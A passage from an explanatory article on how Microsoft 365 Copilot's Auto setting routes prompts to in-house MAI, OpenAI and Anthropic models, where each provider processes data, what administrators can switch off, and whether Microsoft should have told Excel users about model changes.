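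These documents describe no such switch for MAI models. An administrator can't stop Microsoft from answering prompts with its own models, even though they can stop prompts from leaving the company. Blocking Anthropic might send more prompts to MAI models, because Auto would have fewer models to choose from.

The router uses a "homegrown" language model, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's reporting. A Microsoft model may process a prompt to route it, even when GPT or Claude generates the answer. The router's model isn't necessarily an MAI model. Dotson reported that Microsoft had built another of its models, Decision-1.1, on Google's Gemma. Bloomberg counted prompts that MAI models completed, so its count probably didn't include this routing.

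### Where a prompt's data goes

Microsoft's documentation divides the AI models in its online services into three classes. Microsoft hosts and operates some itself, and for those "Data does not leave Microsoft". Subprocessors such as Anthropic handle data under Microsoft's data protection terms. Independent processors handle data under their own terms, and Microsoft's services don't use them unless an administrator turns them on.

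Microsoft's examples of the first class are OpenAI's models on Azure and the image model FLUX. Microsoft doesn't list MAI models, but they almost certainly belong in that class, since Microsoft builds them and runs them on its own hardware.

| | MAI | OpenAI, run by Microsoft | OpenAI, run by OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes the prompt | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
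| Microsoft's data protection terms apply | Yes, by inference | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outside the EU Data Boundary |
| Administrator can turn it off | No setting found | Not with the OpenAI switch | Yes | Yes |
| Excel user can pick it by name | No | Yes, for some models | Yes, for some models | Yes, if allowed |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Anthropic's models fall outside it, so Microsoft's general setting for them is off by default in the EU and the UK. A separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint is on by default for European organisations that opened their accounts after March 25, 2026. A new company in Lyon could therefore have Claude on in Excel and off in the rest of Copilot. This may change on December 9, when Claude will turn on by default in Copilot, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026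 Updates* (2026).

An MAI model should be as safe as OpenAI's models on Azure for a customer whose main worry is where data goes. Other concerns, such as doubts about accuracy, are better reasons to exclude MAI models.

### Should Microsoft have told its users?

Office Watch argued in July that paying customers are entitled to know what produces Copilot's answers. It pointed out that users had until then assumed Auto chose from the models on the menu. It advised companies to retest each Copilot feature, because one they had approved six months earlier might now run on a different model. It also argued that regulated businesses need Microsoft to disclose which model handles each task and, ideally, to give them controls over it. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* repeated the complaint about Auto, although there is little sign that MAI models were answering text prompts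 in Word.

The claim that Microsoft "never told you" was fair in early July but only partly fair by the end of the month. By then Microsoft had disclosed the Excel model in a post by its AI division and on an earnings call, though few Excel users follow either.

Microsoft sent administrators a notice when OpenAI began processing prompts on its own servers, with a date and a way to opt out. It doesn't seem to have sent one for the MAI model in Excel, though a notice could help customers whose formulas have changed. The likely reason for not sending one is that European law requires a company that handles data for others to tell them before it brings in another company to help, and switching to an in-house model doesn't involve a new company.

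A year earlier, Microsoft had told customers in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025) that new models don't change how it handles data, so they didn't need to take any action. It advised against a completely new risk assessment but offered to help customers whose own rules required one. Microsoft also said that OpenAI was not a subprocessor and that model changes would not alter this, but OpenAI became a subprocessor eleven months later.

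The advice is sound on data for the MAI model, but it doesn't address Office Watch's main point. Two models can handle data the same way and build different spreadsheets. tannerbriggs also described how Microsoft might offer customers a new model as an option before adding it to the defaults. Microsoft seems to have skipped that step with the MAI model in Excel.

The case for Auto is still good for most requests. Spataro argues that no single lab is best at everything and that employees shouldn't have to choose a model for each job. Someone who wants a column sorted has no reason to care who built the model, and using a cheap one leaves more computing power for difficult work. Satisfaction with Copilot also rose by nearly another 20% in the quarter to September.

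The argument is much weaker for work that people repeat and rely on. Suppose a finance team uses the same prompt every month to reconcile its accounts. If the July result looks odd, the team needs to know whether the accounts or the model changed, and Auto gives it no easy way to find out. Office Watch's advice to pick a named model for important tasks is sensible, but it only helps for a while. Its July picture of Excel's menu showed GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus 4. By late September, Copilot had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the team would probably have had to retest its prompt anyway.

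Microsoft could address most of the complaint by showing the model's name next to each answer and recording it in the logs that administrators already keep. Users could then leave Auto on and still find out what had changed. At Ignite, Microsoft launched an AI Transparency Initiative with 40 organisations to develop open standards for checking what AI models do. Microsoft wouldn't need to wait for a standard to name the model in Excel and Outlook.
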